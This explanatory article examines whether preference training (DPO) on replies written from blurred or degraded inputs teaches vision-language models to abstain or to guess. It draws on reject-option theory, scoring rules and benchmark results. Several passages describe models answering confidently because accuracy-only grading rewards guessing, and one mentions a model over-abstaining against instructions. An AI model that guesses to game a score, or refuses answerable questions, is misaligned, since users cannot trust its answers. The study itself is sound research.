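# Does preference training on degraded-input negatives teach abstention or confident guessing?

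## What is a degraded-input negative?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers take two replies to the same input, mark one as preferred and the other as rejected, and adjust the model to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on thousands of such pairs changes the model's general behavior, including how readily it answers questions it has no good grounds to answer.

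A degraded-input negative is the rejected half of a preference pair, built from a degraded version of the input. Developers may blur or crop an image, cut a passage out of a document, or leave out context that the question depends on. Much of this work aims to reduce hallucination in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Hallucinations here are fluent statements that the image does not support. Developers hope that contrasting good evidence with bad will make the model rely on its evidence. But a model given a blurred image can also decline to answer, and the same training can change how often it does so, even if nobody intended that.

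Models already differ widely in whether they refuse to answer when the image is missing. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models can combine several views of a scene, also includes a test with the images removed. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused every question about consistency between views and 293 of 300 about spatial reasoning, but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

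In an invented example, a model is shown a photograph of a receipt and asked, "What is the total?" The true total is 48.20, and the starting model reads it correctly when the photograph is sharp. On a blurred copy, it gives the right total 10% of the time, gives a wrong total 60% of the time, and abstains the other 30%, with a reply such as "I cannot read it". *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested real models on damaged identity cards, receipts and invoices, and found them supplying values that were not in the image. The paper's training method rewards a model for transcribing the characters a person could still make out and leaving a space for those nobody could, which amounts to abstaining one character at a time.

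### The preference pair and the DPO loss

Most of the methods discussed here build on direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model to people's choices and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. DPO adjusts the language model directly. It works with the change that training has made so far in the log-probability of a reply $y$ to an input $x$:

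$$g(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

For a single pair, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g(x,y_w)-\beta\,g(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input (the photograph and the question), $y_w$ is the preferred reply, and $y_l$ is the rejected reply. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to reply $y$ on input $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability assigned by the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference; 0.1 is a common choice. Training averages this loss over all the pairs.

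At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so both values of $g$ are zero and the loss is $-\log(1/2)$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta=0.1$, the bracket rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Cutting the rejected reply to a quarter of its starting probability while leaving the preferred reply unchanged would lower the loss by the same amount. DPO rewards a wider gap between the two replies, and the formula has no term for any third reply. If "43.20" loses probability, the loss does not determine whether "48.20", "46.20", or "I cannot read it" gains it.

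Rafailov and colleagues show that each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected reply, with a stronger effect on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. This happens whatever the two replies contain, and the loss does not take into account why a developer rejected one of them.

### Why developers spoil inputs

In the original method, people compare the replies, and Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, cite a price of 3,000 dollars for 10,000 human-rated examples. Their alternative, SeVa, needs neither human raters nor a stronger model as judge. They ask a model the same question twice, once with the original image and once with a distorted copy, and label the first reply preferred and the second rejected. They then train the model on this pair of replies with the original image as input. Their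 questions are mostly about text in pictures, such as book covers, so they are similar to the receipt example.

The method works best when the damage is moderate. On MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language skills, the starting model scored 30.5. Training raised the score to 33.7 with negatives from mirror-flipped images, 37.2 with negatives from lightly noised images and 34.6 with negatives from heavily noised ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the useful negatives are hard ones, meaning answers that are wrong but close to correct.

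Degraded images produce such near misses because the model falls back on which things usually appear together. *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (2024) added noise to the image's internal representation, and the model drifted toward words common in its original training text. POVID, from *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024), likewise distorts images to bring out the hallucinations a model is already prone to.

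How developers degrade an image affects the model's reply. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) hid about 99% of the image's internal representation from the model and asked for the main subject of a picture of a parking meter. The model completed the sentence with "a fire hydrant". When they hid everything, it named a person's face. When they used visual noise instead, it described "a blurry photograph" of what seemed to be a room with a doorway. The remark about blur didn't suit their purpose because they wanted convincing errors, and they designed their procedure partly to avoid generic replies that hint at missing image information. If the goal is abstention, however, the remark about blur is a better reply than a convincing error.

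The receipt has the same ambiguity. Suppose we run the SeVa procedure on 100 blurred copies. Ten replies give the correct total, 48.20. The only filter drops pairs with identical replies, so it removes these ten if their wording matches the reply to the sharp photograph. In the 90 pairs that remain, the rejected reply is a wrong total in 60 and "I cannot read it" in 30. Both enter the loss as $y_l$. Rejecting "43.20" penalises a misreading, while rejecting "I cannot read it" penalises a reply that was honest about the blurred copy but would be false of the sharp photograph on which the model now trains. Much of the disagreement over what these methods teach is about the proportions of these two kinds of rejected reply, and about whether a lesson learned on sharp photographs carries over to blurred ones.

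### Four designs

SeVa is a response contrast: one full input, two replies, and the rejected reply comes from a degraded copy that plays no further part. An input contrast keeps the reply fixed and varies the input, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, do with cropped images. If $x'$ is the degraded input, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g(x,y_w)-\beta\,g(x',y_w)\big)$$

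and training makes the good reply likelier on the full input relative to the degraded one. Developers usually add this term to ordinary DPO. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, choose the degraded image with some care: they mask random parts of the original several times over, measure how far each result has moved from the original in content, and keep the one that has moved furthest.

However, some degraded images still contain the answer. *MCM-DPO* (2025), which trains models to write image descriptions for blind users, compared added noise, an all-black image, a random crop, a rotation and an unrelated picture. Noise gave the best descriptions. The paper concludes that rejected images generally work better when they resemble the original, but rotation came last on all four measures, and the black image beat the crop on three of them. For abstention, it matters more whether the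 answer is still visible. The total on a receipt is still legible when the image is rotated by 30 degrees, but not when the image is replaced with a black one.

A privileged-answer target has no rejected side. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, study a case from mathematics. Two copies of one model work on the same problem, but only the "teacher" copy sees the solution. Training pulls the "student" copy's word-by-word probabilities toward the teacher's. The student therefore learns to imitate text whose confidence rests on information the student lacks.

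An abstention pair trains abstention directly by contrasting an abstention with an answer to the same input. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes DPO studies that train models to answer questions within their knowledge and refuse the rest. In the receipt example, the preferred response should be "I cannot read it" for the blurred receipt and an answer for the sharp one.

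| Design | Input the model is conditioned on in training | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response contrast | Sharp photo | "48.20", written from the sharp photo | The reply written from the blurred copy: "43.20" or "I cannot read it" |
| Input contrast | Sharp photo and blurred copy | "48.20" on the sharp photo | The same "48.20" on the blurred copy |
| Privileged-answer target | Blurred copy | "48.20", written with sight of the sharp photo (a target to imitate) | Nothing |
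| Abstention pair | Blurred copy | "I cannot read it" | "43.20" |
| Abstention pair, answerable case | Sharp photo | "48.20" | "I cannot read it" |

Only the response contrast and the input contrast contain a degraded-input negative in the strict sense. The other two designs put the same components in different positions, so they are the natural comparison.

Published methods often blur these distinctions. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives a version of the POVID loss that scores the reply written from the noisy image on that same image. Amirloo and colleagues, who follow the method's public code, score the reply on the original image. This difference determines whether training affects the model's behaviour on noisy images.

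Other developers train on both inputs deliberately. *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) removes a helpful caption to make the degraded input. It rewards the model for preferring the good reply more strongly when the caption is present, and adds a term to keep the model preferring the good reply when the caption is absent. *RemoteShield* (Min, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collects replies to clear satellite images and to artificially clouded ones, picks the best and the worst from the whole pool, and trains on that pair with both the clear and the clouded image. It scores questions with a fixed set of answers by exact match, so "the cloud hides it" would score zero, the same as a wrong answer, and could become the rejected reply on a clouded image.

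Degraded-input negatives also exist for text. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) add a misleading hint to a question that the model can otherwise answer. The resulting wrong reply is the rejected one, and the preferred one is a correct reply that usually comes from the question without the hint. They then reuse the pair with the misleading hint, no hint, a correct hint and an irrelevant hint. They say they want correct answers rather than refusals, which is reasonable here because a false hint leaves the question as answerable as it was, whereas blurring an image may make a question less answerable.

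### What counts as an abstention

Wen and colleagues define abstention broadly, as any refusal to answer, and sort the reasons for it into the query, the model's knowledge and human values. For degraded inputs, the relevant sense is narrower: the model abstains because the query lacks the necessary evidence or because the model does not know the answer. Safety refusals are instead based on human values. A model that declines to read out a stranger's card number from a sharp photograph is refusing for safety, and a rise in such refusals would not show whether it had learned to notice blur.

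Hedged answers are harder to classify. Under Wen and colleagues' scheme, "I'm not sure, but it looks like 43.20" is a partial abstention. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on physics questions about videos, counts a hedged reply as an answer if it still commits to one. That rule suits the receipt example, since a person filing expenses would probably copy the number down. But the hedge includes a warning that a bare "43.20" lacks, so it isn't a confident guess either. A study that reports only "answered" and "abstained" will miss a shift between confident and hedged answers.

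Researchers define abstention differently, so their abstention rates are not directly comparable. OneScene-Bench counts only explicit statements that the question needs the missing image. TRAPSBench also accepts "neither" in reply to a two-way choice. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) uses a judge model to check whether the reply refuses because the image gives too little evidence, which excludes safety refusals. A separate check tests whether the reply names the right missing evidence. A stock reply such as "I cannot read it" could pass the first check and fail the second.

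### The question

Many of these training methods have reportedly reduced hallucinations on intact images, but that result doesn't show what happens when the evidence is gone. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies the decision whether to attempt an answer separately, which is a useful distinction here. To test a model after training, one can give it a new degraded input, such as a blurred photograph of a different receipt, and measure how often it gives the right total, gives a wrong one, or abstains.

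The starting model gave 10% correct totals, 60% wrong totals and 30% abstentions on blurred receipts. If training moves those figures to 10%, 80% and 10%, it has taught confident guessing, provided that the wrong totals come without a warning. If it moves them to 10%, 30% and 60%, it has taught abstention, at least on blurred receipts. A result of 40%, 30% and 30% would mean that the model reads blurred receipts better but declines just as often. The sharp photographs need checking too, because a model that declined every receipt would look excellent on the blurred ones. Whether 60% abstention is better than 30% depends on how much worse a wrong total is than no total.

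## When should a model abstain, and which scores reward it?

Comparing a wrong total with no total requires a score for each. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct total and 0 for "I cannot read it", and loses $L$ points for a wrong total. The starting model, with 10 correct totals and 60 wrong ones on 100 blurred receipts, scores $10-60L$. If training turns half of the wrong totals into abstentions, the score becomes $10-30L$, which is higher for any positive $L$. At $L=3$, the score rises from −170 to −80, but a model that abstained on every blurred receipt would score higher still, at 0.

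Taken together, the starting model's 70 answers are worth having only if $L$ is below one sixth. But some blurred receipts are easier to read than others, and a sensible policy would answer those and abstain on the rest. The theory of where to set the cutoff is almost seventy years old.

### Chow's rule

Research on abstention began with machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) studied when such a machine should name a character and when it should reject it, given that worn printing or noise in the device could corrupt the character. Chow used statistical decision theory to find the choice with the lowest expected cost. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then worked out how errors and rejections trade off under the best rule.

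Let a wrong answer cost 1, a rejection cost $c$, and a correct answer cost nothing. If a candidate answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it costs $1-p$ on average, because that is how often it is wrong. Rejecting costs $c$ for certain. Answering is therefore cheaper when $1-p<c$, that is, when

$$p>1-c$$

When there are several candidates, the most probable one has the smallest $1-p$. The model should therefore give that candidate if its probability exceeds the answer threshold, $t = 1-c$, and abstain otherwise.

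The rule is the same in points. Set the penalty for an error at $t/(1-t)$, and the expected score of answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. Suppose a receipt is so blurred that the model's best reading has a 40% chance of being right ($p = 0.4$), and the threshold $t$ is 0.75. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the expected score for answering is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. Abstaining scores 0, so the model should abstain. If a clearer photograph raised $p$ to 0.8, the expected score would be 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and the model should answer.

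Papers in this field write the same rule on three scales, which can make equivalent scores look different:

| Outcome | Points with a penalty | Chow's costs | Points with credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Abstention | 0 | $1-t$ | $t$ |
| Wrong answer | $-t/(1-t)$ | 1 | 0 |

To follow the rule, a model only has to determine which side of each threshold a probability falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with a rejection cost of 0.2. The best policy is to answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answer "no" when it is below 0.2, and abstain in between. A probability of 0.88 therefore leads to the same answer as 0.96.

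The estimate still has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives an example with small open language models. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, corrected the resulting probabilities against known results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied them to PopQA, another set of factual questions. With a threshold of 0.75, this policy answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than always abstaining. Blur could cause the same kind of failure. If a model's probabilities are accurate on sharp photographs but too high on blurred ones, following Chow's rule will produce confident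 guesses.

### Risk and coverage

Often there is no agreed penalty for a wrong answer. Selective classification, which El-Yaniv and Wiener developed in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), measures coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, separately from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering usually raises both.

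An invented example shows how to draw the curve. A model reads ten receipts of varying sharpness, and we record its confidence in each total and sort the receipts from most to least confident. The model then answers only the first, then the first two, and so on. The last two columns give the running score with an error penalty of 1 (a threshold of 0.5) and of 3 (a threshold of 0.75).

| Receipts answered | Confidence in the last one | Result on the last one | Coverage | Risk | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
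|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | correct | 10% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.93 | correct | 20% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.88 | correct | 30% | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.81 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.74 | correct | 50% | 20% | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.62 | correct | 60% | 17% | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.55 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 3 | −1 |
| 8 | 0.41 | wrong | 80% | 38% | 2 | −4 |
| 9 | 0.30 | correct | 90% | 33% | 3 | −3 |
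| 10 | 0.18 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 2 | −6 |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Here it starts at zero and climbs unevenly to 40%. If the model's confidence had nothing to do with whether it was right, the curve would hover around 40% all the way along. The best stopping point depends on the penalty: six answers when an error costs 1 point, three when it costs 3. With no penalty at all, stopping early gains nothing. (Ten receipts are far too few to set a threshold in practice. Taking the stated confidences at face value with a threshold of 0.75 would mean answering four, and the unlucky fourth wipes out the gain from the other three.)

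The curve depends only on the order of the confidences. If training raised all ten above 0.9 without changing their order, the curve would stay the same, but a model with a fixed threshold of 0.75 would answer everything. So preference training can change abstention in two ways. It can move a model along its existing curve, making it more or less willing to answer, or it can change the curve by making the model better or worse at telling its good readings from its bad ones. We can't tell which happened from the abstention rate alone.

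Moon made both kinds of comparison, testing twelve versions of four small open models on 500 factual questions. When Moon applied a threshold from outside the model, using probabilities corrected on the same questions, the models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, with average accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%. When Moon instead stated the threshold in the prompt and told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they answered 7–9% at every threshold, with an accuracy of 81–84%. When both methods answered the same share of questions, Moon found no clear difference in how well they chose which ones to answer. The external threshold did better at 0.5, probably because it let the models answer more questions.

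Two results show what the framework can guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider a classifier that learns from error-free examples and chooses from a set of rules, one of which is exactly right. If it answers only where all the rules that fit its examples agree, it never makes a mistake, though it may rarely answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), take a trained network and use labelled examples to find a confidence threshold that keeps risk within a level the user accepts. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they could guarantee a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability while still answering almost 60% of the time, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. But the guarantee holds only for new images like those used to set the threshold, so it may not hold for a batch of blurred images.

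Chow's version of the curve plots errors as a share of all inputs against the share rejected. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies the analysis to quantum measurement, notes that the curve's slope equals the rejection threshold $c$. Inputs at the threshold are wrong with probability $c$, so rejecting 100 more of them removes $100c$ errors. Early on, when the model is rejecting inputs it would get wrong 60% of the time, 100 rejections remove 60 errors. By the time it is rejecting inputs with a 10% chance of error, 100 rejections remove only 10 errors and discard 90 correct answers.

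### Learning when to reject

Both approaches so far take a model's confidence and put a threshold on it. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection* (2016), train two functions together instead: a predictor $h$, which gives the answer, and a rejection function $r$, which decides whether to give it. The loss on an input $x$ with true answer $y$ is

$$\ell=\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)>0]+c\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)\leq 0]$$

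where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If $r(x)$ is positive, the system answers and pays 1 for an error. Otherwise it abstains and pays $c$. This loss jumps between values and is hard to minimise directly, so Cortes and colleagues replace it with smoother upper bounds that allow ordinary optimisation.

If the predictor's probabilities were exactly right, Chow's threshold would be optimal and a separate rejection function would be unnecessary. But a real predictor's confidence can be high when it should be low. A model can assign high probability to an answer like the fire hydrant in Amirloo and colleagues' experiment, so a threshold on its confidence might fail to reject that answer. A separate rejection function could learn to detect from the input that most of the picture was missing.

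The cost $c$ can also differ between inputs, as in the general form of the loss in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). When a model abstains on a receipt, $c$ is small if the customer can photograph it again and much larger if they have thrown it away.

DPO has no separate rejection function, so the same word probabilities produce both the answer and the abstention. It also has no explicit penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty is implicit in the label of an abstention pair, because whoever marks "I cannot read it" as the preferred reply to a photograph has already decided that the model's chance of reading it correctly is too low. Two developers who disagree about how bad a wrong total is would label the same photograph differently, and the finished pair would not show which view the labeler held.

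### Scores for a stated probability

A model could also give its best reading along with a number, such as "43.20, and I am 40% sure", and let the user decide whether to rely on it. Scoring the number takes a rule that gives the model no reason to misstate it. Let $q$ be the stated probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the squared error,

$$B=(q-y)^2$$

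and the logarithmic score is $-\ln q$ if the answer is correct and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected score is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. The proof for the Brier score is short. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on what the model reports. The first is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the model minimizes its expected score only by reporting $p$. With $p=0.4$, reporting 0.4 gives an expected score of 0.24, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.49. A score based on the plain distance $|q-y|$ lacks this property. With $p=0.4$, its expected value is $0.4+0.2q$, so the model would do best to report zero.

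Proper scores and Chow's rule turn out to be closely related. Suppose a user applies Chow's rule to the stated probability $q$ at some threshold $t$, using the answer when $q$ is above $t$ and ignoring it otherwise. Multiply the points by $1-t$ and measure the loss against the better of the two choices. Using a wrong answer then loses $t$, and ignoring a correct one loses $1-t$. Now add up the losses over every threshold from 0 to 1. If the answer is wrong, the user loses something at each threshold below $q$. If it is correct, the losses come at the thresholds above $q$:

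$$\int_0^q t\,dt=\frac{q^2}{2},\qquad \int_q^1(1-t)\,dt=\frac{(1-q)^2}{2}$$

Doubling these gives the Brier score. Weighting each threshold by $1/\big(t(1-t)\big)$ instead gives the logarithmic score. Schervish showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) that proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of this kind, differing in how much weight they put on each threshold. The logarithmic score weights the extremes heavily, so it penalizes false certainty severely. If a model reports 0.99 and is wrong, it scores 0.98 on the Brier scale and 4.6 on the logarithmic one. At 0.9999, the Brier score barely changes, while the logarithmic score doubles to 9.2.

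The link also implies that a reward with a single threshold can teach a model when to abstain at that threshold, but not how to state its confidence for users who would set a different one. For example, at $t=0.75$, a model with a true probability of 0.8 gets the same score whether it reports 0.76 or 0.99.

Proper scores reward accurate confidence in the model's answer, whether or not the answer is correct. A model that deliberately wrote a wrong total and reported a zero probability of being correct would get a perfect Brier score. Training on such a score therefore also requires a reward for correct answers.

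### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Most tests of language models count correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones or using stated probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models guess. They imagine a Model A that signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates, and a Model B that is similar but always guesses where A would abstain. B ranks higher on these tests because some of its guesses will be right.

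Kalai and colleagues state formally that abstaining is never the best reply when a grader awards 1 to some replies and 0 to the rest, including every abstention. Whatever the model believes about the right answer, at least one reply must have some chance of earning the point, and an abstention has none. In Chow's terms, the answer threshold is zero. Such grading still favours a guess when a model searches for evidence and finds nothing useful. The result also applies to the exact-match scoring that Min and colleagues use in training on satellite images.

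Such grading is common. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though "I don't know" might still score below a reasonable reply containing a hallucination. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a blind guess on a four-choice test such as MMLU is worth a quarter of a point on average.

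OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Applying penalties to those results reverses the ranking:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
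| Always abstaining | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini leads by two percentage points on accuracy, but it falls behind once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points. That penalty corresponds to an answer threshold of 4%, and hardly anyone would want an answer to a factual question with so low a chance of being right.

The incentive argument shows which behaviour a score favours, but not that the score caused it. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Ravikumar separates the reward used during training from the rankings developers consult when choosing which model to release. A leaderboard affects those rankings directly, but it affects the training reward only when developers also train on the same questions. That seems right, and it leaves open how much of the guessing in current models comes from leaderboards.

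Kalai and colleagues propose to keep the established tests but state the penalty in the prompt. The prompt would include an instruction to answer only if more than, say, 75% confident, along with the points for each outcome. Several national exams, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers and told candidates about the penalty. Without a stated penalty, a model has to use the same trade-off between answering and abstaining on every test, and no single trade-off suits them all. With the penalty stated, one model could in principle do best on all of them. (The preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but it should be 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) Kalai and colleagues admit that the scheme is crude because it treats all errors alike. A total that is wrong by a cent is penalised as much as one that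 is wrong by a thousand dollars, whereas the ideal penalty would depend on the harm done in each use.

The same four researchers published the argument in *Nature* in April 2026, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, with a test of four frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, the notes that accompany the code, each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The prompt stated the scoring rule in one condition and contained only the question in the other, where the researchers rescored the same answers at each penalty. They also tried a simple remedy, asking each question twice and counting the reply as "I don't know" if the two answers disagreed.

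According to Moon, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than a policy of always abstaining. That can happen only if a model's accuracy on the questions it answers is below the threshold. So even when instructed to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right, all four still answered too often and were wrong on more than a quarter of the questions they answered.

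Moon's smaller models mostly did not respond even that much. With the scoring rule stated at a threshold of 0.75, all twelve versions scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Some models answered questions at a high threshold that they had declined at a lower one, which no fixed belief about the answer could justify. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about frontier systems. It does show that a high abstention rate can come from the wording of a prompt rather than from weighing risk. Models can also be too cautious. Moon cites an experiment in which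 GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions despite being told to answer whenever it was at least 10% sure.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test, does penalize errors. It scores 6,000 factual questions from −100 to 100, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. An error subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. Ravikumar reports that only three of the 36 models in the original study scored above zero. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page has listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. But the choice of penalty still matters. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so a score of 43 implies that it got about 24% wrong. With a penalty of 3, the same replies would score about −5, slightly worse than the zero it would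 get by always abstaining, though a model told of the higher penalty might well answer less often.

### Probably correct or supported?

All of these scores depend on the probability that an answer is correct. None of them depends on where that probability comes from.

Suppose eight out of ten receipts from a café are for 4.50. A model receives a completely black photograph, with a prompt saying it shows a receipt from this café, and replies "4.50". The reply has an 80% chance of being correct. At a threshold of 0.75 its expected score is 0.2, so the model should answer under Chow's rule. Yet the photograph contains no evidence for the total. Someone checking an expense claim would want to know that the model had not read the receipt, and they couldn't tell this from "4.50" alone.

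A confidence threshold tests whether an answer is probably correct, not whether the input supports it. A threshold of 0.9 would stop the guess about the café, but it would also stop a reading of a slightly blurred receipt that was based entirely on the visible digits and 85% likely to be right. But if 95% of the café's receipts were for 4.50, the guess would pass. A more direct check is to swap the photograph for a different one and see whether the answer changes. If the model still outputs "4.50" with the same confidence, it was not relying on the photograph.

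The stricter standard fits scoring theory only if it is built into the definition of a correct answer. If the grader marks any total given for a black photograph as wrong, the chance of a point is zero and the model should abstain at every threshold above zero. Mirage rates apply that standard by measuring how often a model answers about a blank or wrong image as if it supported the question. A test that compares replies with the true total would instead reward the café guess four times out of five.

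Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence is a better guide to whether its answer is correct than to whether the question is answerable. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) sorted questions put to five language models into those a model answered correctly, answerable ones it got wrong, and those with no valid answer. Wagner then tested how well the probabilities of the answer's words separated these groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.64 to 0.84 for separating correct answers from wrong ones, but only 0.54 to 0.67 for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption, the probabilities did little better than chance.

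The models' internal activations did contain some of the missing information. A simple classifier reading them scored 0.69 to 0.73 on the Reddit questions. It scored 0.97 or more on the first set, but a classifier that saw only the words of those questions scored 0.87, so much of that success may reflect how the unanswerable questions were worded. When Wagner tried to keep both kinds of failure below fixed limits, separate thresholds for answerability and correctness worked better than a single threshold on confidence. For the 8-billion-parameter model, two thresholds let through 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for one. These tests used unanswerable text questions rather than blurred images, so the result may not carry over directly. Still, it suggests that rewarding a model for being confident in its answers will not necessarily teach it to notice when it has nothing to base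 an answer on.

A model may also be able to answer a question but be given no correct option. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) takes multiple-choice questions, removes the correct option and scores the replies with a penalty for errors. It separately examines questions the model had answered correctly before the change, where picking one of the remaining options can't be explained by an inability to answer the original question.

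The two standards can also conflict in the other direction. Suppose a sharp photograph shows a long handwritten bill, and a person could read the total but the model gets it right only 40% of the time. At a threshold of 0.75, the model should abstain because its answer is too likely to be wrong. Abstaining is the right decision by expected score, but it counts as a false abstention when judged by what the photograph shows.

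## What happens when the rejected answer was written from a degraded input?

A response contrast rejects whatever the model wrote about the degraded input, whether that was a wrong total or "I cannot read it". Its effect on abstention therefore depends on how often the rejected replies are abstentions. That frequency differs a good deal between published methods, mostly by accident, since the methods were designed to reduce hallucination and improve accuracy.

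### How developers make the negatives

Five of the methods date from 2024, and all five used LLaVA, a family of open vision-language models then popular with researchers.

POVID, the method in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, uses two kinds of rejected reply. For the first, GPT-4V adds plausible mistakes to 17,000 correct answers. For the second, the model being trained receives a noisy image and, at each position, the correct answer up to that point. Its most probable next word goes into the rejected reply. For example, after "there are a knife and", "fork" becomes more probable than the correct word, "plate", as the noise increases. With still more noise, the most probable word becomes "pixel", so the paper keeps the noise low enough for people to recognise the image.

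Because the procedure works word by word, it can almost never produce a complete abstention. Suppose the correct answer is "The total is 48.20", and on a noisy receipt the most probable first word is "I". The procedure records "I", but then finds the most probable word after "The", the first word of the correct answer, so it doesn't continue with "cannot read it". The results can be nonsense, as when Amirloo and colleagues ran the procedure on a picture of a parking meter and one rejected reply described "a blalla meter".

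Bootstrapped preference optimization (BPO), from *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, takes its preferred replies from about 168,000 annotated examples. The model writes some of the rejected replies freely, from a noisy representation of the image. For others, the model's language component inserts common errors into correct answers. The instructions for this step include an example in which the correct description says a wristwatch's hands "are not visible" and the altered one says they point to 3 o'clock. This pair favours admitting that something can't be seen over inventing it, but it doesn't involve a degraded image.

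In SeVa, too, the model writes the rejected answer freely. SeVa started with 16,000 image-question pairs and removed those where the model gave the same answer with and without the distortion, which was about half of them, leaving about 8,000. Most abstentions would survive that filter because they would differ from the answer to the undistorted image.

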